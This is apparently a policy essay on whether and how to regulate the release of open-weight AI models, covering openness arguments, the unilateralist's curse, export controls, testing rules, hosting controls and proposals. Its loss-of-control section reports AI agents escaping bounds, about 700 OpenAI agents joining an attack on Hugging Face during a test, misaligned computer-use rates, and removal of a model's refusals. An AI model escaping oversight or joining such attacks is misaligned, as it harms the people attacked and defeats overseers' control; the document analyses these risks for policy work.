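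Bostrom gives a better reason to value outsiders. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether their AI is capable but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside researchers are less invested in the project and may correct this bias. He adds that the effect could reverse if the developer is unusually careful, because less conscientious outsiders might dilute its work. He recommends letting outsiders contribute to safety work when this doesn't require disclosing too much sensitive information, which is much closer to supervised access than to a public download.

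An older argument for openness supports a similar conclusion. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* discusses a 1989 essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who held that secrecy in military technology does a country more harm than good in the long run. Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. For AI, that would cover test results, incident reports and known failures, whereas few voters or legislators would learn anything from model weights.

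### Few holders or many

The signatories are right to warn about single points of failure in ordinary service. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, customers around the world lost access at once, while a company running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. Free alternatives also limit what closed developers can charge. According to Cybernews, the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

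The larger fear is about political power. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and determine its values. Bostrom weighed this fear against the prospect that openness would make the race closer, so that a leader who paused to work on safety would lose the lead.

In Bostrom's example, designing and testing a way to control an advanced AI takes six months after the rest of the system works. Open-weight models have recently lagged the most advanced models by about four months, so a developer that stopped for six months while others continued would fall behind models that anyone can download. Bostrom also imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a very large lead could use it and stay ahead.

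Bostrom was writing about published code and scientific results, so his argument needs some adjustment for model weights. Z.ai and Moonshot AI would be just as close to the frontier if they kept their weights private. Publishing weights lets many more developers get close, because they can train a finished model further instead of paying for a new one. This probably adds competitors to the race without slowing or speeding its leaders much.

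Open release also spreads the use of a model more widely than the ability to make one. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists the Chinese models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models. A user who depends on one of these can keep the current version forever but has no say in whether the company releases the next. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, which would at least add suppliers.

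Equal access to weights does not give everyone equal power. Bostrom pointed out that once algorithms are free, computing power matters more, and governments and rich companies have most of it. A dissident group and the state that persecutes it could download the same model, but the state could run far more copies. If a single new idea mattered more than hardware, openness could help an unknown small group get ahead of everyone, so Bostrom left open whether existing powers would gain or lose.

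He saw one way openness could calm a race. Developers have less reason to cut corners on safety if they are sure they will share in the benefits even when a rival wins. But a developer's promise to share isn't credible if it may stop sharing later. OpenAI started out promising to share its work and now keeps its best models closed, which shows why rivals might doubt such a promise.

Bostrom thought that a tighter race would affect political power in ways that were, on balance, probably bad for humanity's long-term survival, partly because many rival powers would find it harder to agree on limits. He called the analysis preliminary. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is more likely than a loss of control could accept all of his reasoning and still prefer openness.

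### Whether restriction is the greater danger

Some critics think governments are more likely to cause harm by restricting open models than criminals are by using them. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that the greater risk at present is to innovation and liberty. In its view, if the state favours closed models, it gains more influence over which information and services people can reach, and American developers lose ground abroad. Cato accepts that cybersecurity raises real questions but thinks they apply to AI generally.

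The point about government influence is reasonable, and a recent order from Washington, which led to the suspension of Fable 5, gives it some support. Cato's treatment of security is much thinner. It doesn't estimate how much open weights help attackers, and it mistakenly names Claude as the system that attacked Hugging Face.

Other sceptics question the motives behind the warnings. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held" but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Rules that burdened open models would help both companies, though most signatories of the July letter have financial interests too. Such interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't make a claim false.

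Some also claim that the danger is exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a July test by American and British government institutes in which Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models with their safeguards off averaged 20. Within weeks Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which built complete attacks on the same benchmark in Anthropic's tests. The July result fairly described Kimi K3, but it soon became a poor guide to open-weight models in general.

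When the evidence is this unsettled, the right policy depends partly on which mistake is easier to correct. A government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but no developer can withdraw published weights. This favours caution, but less than it would if lifting a restriction always undid its effects. Companies that gain a dominant position while rivals are restricted may keep it afterwards, and governments do not always give up powers they no longer need.

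### Open release and loss of control

Open release makes it harder to stop an AI system that goes outside its bounds, because nobody can monitor or recall all the copies. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, 18.8 per cent of outcomes were misaligned with GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. A closed developer can retire the worse model for all its customers, but if that model's weights were open, people could keep running it for years.

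Monitoring affects how long an escape lasts. Suppose that a company and a scattered group of private users each run 100,000 agents, and that one agent in 10,000 escapes each year, so each group has ten escapes. If the company takes one day to notice each escape and private users take 100, the company's agents spend a total of ten days outside their bounds and the private users' agents spend 1,000. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's missed warnings show that companies do not always notice quickly.

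Supporters of openness reply that many comparable systems could hold back one that escaped, while a single dominant system would face no such check. Altman made a similar argument in 2015. Bostrom doubted it because having several AIs does not ensure that any of them will act in people's interest. He compared the situation to that of the other human species that once lived alongside ours, which gained little from competition among modern humans. AIs built from the same design may also share a flaw, and open weights make this more likely because thousands of products can run on one downloaded file.

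The attack on Hugging Face provides a little evidence for each side. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined in, and there is no sign that the ones that declined tried to stop them. But these agents came from one developer and were taking the same test, so they were a poor check on one another. GLM-5.2, from a different developer, later helped to work out what they had done. People directed that work after the break-in, so it shows that a variety of models can help human defenders, but not that AIs will restrain each other unprompted.

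Open release could also make loss of control less likely by giving more researchers realistic systems in which to study failures. Models that are some months old can provide much of this benefit. If loss of control begins with the most capable systems, it will probably begin inside the companies that build them. In that case, publishing older weights does little harm and may help outsiders develop tests and safeguards. Publishing the newest weights, however, would move the same danger to places with no monitoring.

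Nobody can recall or centrally monitor published weights, and experiments support the claim that access to weights helps some safety research. But nobody has measured how much either of these changes the chance of losing control, or seen how several very powerful AIs would behave towards one another. People who mainly fear a single dominant system, or the few who would command it, may accept more small escapes to avoid that outcome, while people who think one escape could be irreversible will not. No current test can show which of them is right.

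## Rules for release and what they can reach

If nine developers keep their dangerous models private and a tenth publishes a comparable one, anyone can get the capability. Rules on release therefore have to cover nearly every developer able to publish such a model. As of December 2026, these developers are spread across several countries, and no government has authority over all of them.

### One releaser is enough

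In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement. Even if they all mean well, the action goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic of them approves.

Suppose ten developers each have a model that would be dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent. If publication needed approval from six of the ten, that chance would fall to about 3 in a million.

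| Situation | Chance that at least one developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Ten developers, each with a 5% chance of error | 40% |
| Twenty such developers | 64% |
| Ten developers, but a law reliably stops five of them | 23% |
| Ten developers with better tests, each with a 1% chance of error | 10% |

In this example, improving every developer's tests does more good than a perfect ban that covers half the developers. The figures depend on the developers' errors being independent. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, the chance of any release would fall towards 5 per cent, but all ten might then publish together.

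Bostrom and his co-authors suggested that people in this position should treat others' restraint as evidence of danger. A developer that wants to publish could ask why nine equally well-informed rivals have not. With AI models the answer may be commercial, because a company that sells access has a reason to keep even a harmless model private, which makes its restraint weak evidence.

The same arithmetic is also a reason not to give everyone a veto. If any of ten parties could block a release, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one, together they would block about 40 per cent of safe models.

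### Seven ways to intervene

Governments, companies and developers can intervene at several points, listed here in roughly the order in which they take effect.

| Measure | Who can apply it | Whom it misses | Effect once people have copied the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Countries that supply advanced chips | Developers that already have enough chips, or can rent or smuggle them | Limits how many copies people in the targeted country can run |
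| Limits on distillation | Closed developers, courts and sanctions officials | Rivals that improve their models by other means | None on the published model |
| Tests before release | Developers, or a government with authority over them | Foreign developers and anyone the rule exempts | The results can still warn defenders |
| Staged release | The developer | Developers that publish at once | None, though defenders keep any repairs they made while waiting |
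| Controls by hosting companies | Sites that store weights and firms that rent out computers | People with their own copy and hardware | Can remove public copies and turn away customers |
| Liability | Legislatures and courts | Developers beyond a court's reach, or too poor to pay | Can compensate victims |
| Stronger defences | Software makers, governments and suppliers of synthetic DNA | People who cannot or do not install repairs | Keep working |

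### Chips and export controls

Chip controls can delay a dangerous model by making it harder to train. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but with large exceptions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, enough for 17 simultaneous training runs of 50,000 chips each. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main chip involved.

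Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November. Members of Congress want to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

Chip controls did not prevent Chinese companies from building GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, though they might have built better models sooner without the controls. The controls may also encourage open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve customers while training their next models. If a company publishes its weights, other people can supply the computers needed to run the model.

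A government can also treat access to a model as an export, as the United States did in the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the order required a licence to give any foreign person access, even inside the United States, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model and not just to chips.

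The order worked because Anthropic ran the computers. A similar order could stop an American company from publishing weights, because foreigners could download them. It would not affect copies that people already have, or weights that a Chinese company publishes. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would not fully stop their spread and might reduce American influence. It notes that the Biden administration's planned controls on model weights covered only closed models.

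### Limits on distillation

Closed developers can check who opens accounts and watch for bulk collection of outputs, and governments can punish companies that evade these checks. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. American officials had taken no punitive action against such companies by November, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

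The companies that signed July's letter in defence of open weights wanted narrower measures. CEPA, a think tank, reports that they asked policymakers to address unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" and to leave the general technique alone, since every major laboratory uses it. Sanctions could make an offending company lose customers and suppliers, which might deter others, but the model it had already published would keep working.

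### Testing before release

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them. The American testing framework nevertheless exempts open-weight models from American companies. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release. On 4 August officials told AI companies that this meant only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which developers would submit voluntarily (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

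*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the White House does not intend to publish the framework and that exempt models may face review later if their capabilities jump. These details come from unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check the exact terms.

The exemption is easier to defend while American open-weight models trail Chinese ones, because publishing a weaker model adds little risk. That argument would fail as soon as an American company published the most capable open-weight model. The framework also does not bind Chinese developers. The government's testers at CAISI could assess GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 once they were public, so defenders learned what to expect, but the testers could not delay either release.

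The European Union's binding AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the code describes published models as hard to monitor. It therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on a model.

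Under the European rules, a person who modifies a published model can become responsible for it, but only if the change is large. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that the change should count as large if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took less than a ten-thousandth of the card-hours in the frontier training run whose cost was estimated earlier. By that measure, a person who removed a large model's refusals would take on none of the developer's duties.

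The AI Act covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. Its fines are a serious threat to a company with European customers, but much less of a threat to one that posts model weights online and earns nothing in Europe.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model could help attackers as well as defenders. Tse and colleagues, in a framework Z.ai co-wrote, describe three stages: vetted security companies tested the model in controlled settings, then more users gained access through Z.ai's service, and finally Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

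The two-week delay left time for about two browser updates but made almost no difference to equipment that takes a year to repair. It was more useful as a chance to cancel the release, since Z.ai could have kept the weights private if the early testers had found something alarming. But Z.ai decided for itself whether the results were good enough, while competing with other companies for users.

Developers can use a licence to attach conditions to published weights, though the conditions deter only people who worry about being sued. Chinese developers often impose few conditions. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, 81 per cent of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters use that licence or the similarly permissive Apache 2.0, compared with 29 per cent of American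 ones. Stricter terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

### Hosting companies

Tse and colleagues identify the companies that distribute and run published models as the main remaining point of control. Sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese platform ModelScope can check users' identities and remove dangerous versions. These sites struggle to track altered copies, because people who re-upload them often drop the original restrictions on use. Researchers can sometimes work out which model a copy descends from, or find a hidden mark in its weights, but a determined person can defeat both methods.

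Companies that rent out computers may be able to do more. The five cards needed for a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 would cost over $125,000 to buy, so many criminals would have to rent them. A rental company could require identification and investigate suspicious use. These checks would not stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded gang with its own hardware. Honest customers would also lose some privacy, and privacy is a common reason for choosing an open-weight model.

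### Liability and powers to block

A developer could be more careful before publishing a model if it might have to pay for the damage the model causes. Tse and colleagues say nobody has settled who is responsible when someone alters a published model and causes harm. A victim would also have to show which model the attacker used, and a privately run model may leave no record.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms even when the law is clear. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, which makes the expected harm $1 billion. A company worth $2 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $20 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if an insurer would accept the risk.

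*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A blocking order could stop an American company from publishing a model, but a shutdown order would come too late for weights that people had already downloaded.

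A bipartisan draft from June shows how a rule can fail to cover the developers that matter most for open weights. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would make large developers hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. But it applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of that, so even an American company of its size would have been exempt.

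The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which would set duties according to what a system can do. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it in November and that the other had not yet agreed to the changes. Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

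### Defences that do not depend on the releaser

Faster software patches, safer programming and screening of synthetic DNA orders help regardless of who released a model, who stole it or which country it came from. They are therefore the only measures here that avoid the unilateralist's curse.

Under the framework from Tse and colleagues, whether a model is safe enough to publish depends on how well a society can withstand its misuse. This is sensible, but a published model reaches every society at once. A developer in a country with good hospitals and modern software may judge a release tolerable when it isn't for people elsewhere, who have no say in the decision.

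Governments have to start this work before a dangerous model appears, because open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months and much of the work takes longer than that.

### What China might do

The Chinese government probably has more influence than any other over the most capable open-weight models, since most of them are Chinese. Webster writes that it can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. The government evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 dangerous enough to block.

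In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in AI. Some observers took the speech as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster thinks it shows an unresolved tension, because Chinese policy has long insisted on development and security together. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and users abroad, and they undercut expensive American rivals.

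Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a ban, since the Chinese state already monitors the platforms they could use to reach many people. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to prompt one. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If adopted, these restrictions could quickly reduce the supply of new frontier open-weight models, but existing copies would remain.

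### Four proposals and what they assume about other countries

**Tiers based on capability.** Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as its tested safety justifies. Tse and colleagues propose a version of this with three zones. A developer may fully release a green-zone model only if the risk would still be acceptable after someone removed its safeguards. A yellow-zone model should get a restricted or staged release, and a red-zone model should not be released until a new evaluation. Tse and colleagues set the danger thresholds lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

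The great advantage of tiers over a ban is that most models can stay open. But once a yellow-zone model moves from staged release to public download, it is as exposed as a green one, so the stages help only if they lead to repairs or a real chance that public release will be refused. The proposal also assumes that developers in other countries will apply similar tiers. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can now publish what another considers too dangerous. It is encouraging that Z.ai helped write a tiered framework, but the framework is voluntary and the developer judges its own model.

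**Mandatory tests for open and closed models alike.** If the law required testing, developers could not choose to skip it. For the tests to be fair, they would have to examine each model in the form users receive. Testers could leave a closed model's filters on, but they would have to fine-tune an open-weight model as an attacker might. Some open-weight models would fail when equally capable closed models passed, because the risks differ.

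This proposal would work best if other governments required comparable tests. If only the United States did, fewer developers could release a dangerous model by mistake, but Chinese companies could still publish one, and American companies would bear the costs and delays. These burdens are easier to justify if American models are ahead, because a mistaken American release would then add the most danger.

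**A safe harbour tied to regular open releases.** American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if the laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk tests. The proposal assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing good models, and that businesses will switch to American ones if those are as useful.

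The Manhattan Institute concedes that the models must fall in a narrow range where they are strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish. That range may disappear, because an American model that understood software well enough to replace GLM-5.3 might also be good enough at building attacks to fail the risk tests. The trade would still give businesses a supplier outside Beijing's control, but it would increase the number of developers publishing strong models without removing any Chinese ones.

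**No special restriction.** Supporters of this position would regulate harmful uses but not the publication of weights. They assume that foreign models would replace any American ones that a rule kept private, so a restriction would cost American companies business without making anyone safer. American demand for Chinese models supports this assumption. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report from November, which found that 60 per cent of American requests through the routing service OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. The figure excludes models that companies run on their own computers, so it may understate the use of open-weight models.

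American policy in December 2026 is close to this position and in some respects goes further, towards promoting open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to support American open models by identifying barriers to their use. The bill cleared a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), an announcement from his office. It would also require regular public notices about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, calls this a double standard. The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times, but neither the bill nor a disclosure rule would affect a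 criminal who has downloaded a model.

The argument that foreigners will publish anyway is strong as long as Chinese companies release models at least as capable as any American open-weight one. It would be much weaker if Beijing stopped those releases, or if an American company were about to publish something well ahead of them. A government could prepare for either case by requiring tests only of open-weight models more capable than any already public. At present this rule would burden few American developers, and it would cover the releases most likely to add danger. A series of releases could still raise the total risk in small steps, and Beijing and the company that built the next Chinese model would still decide whether to release it.
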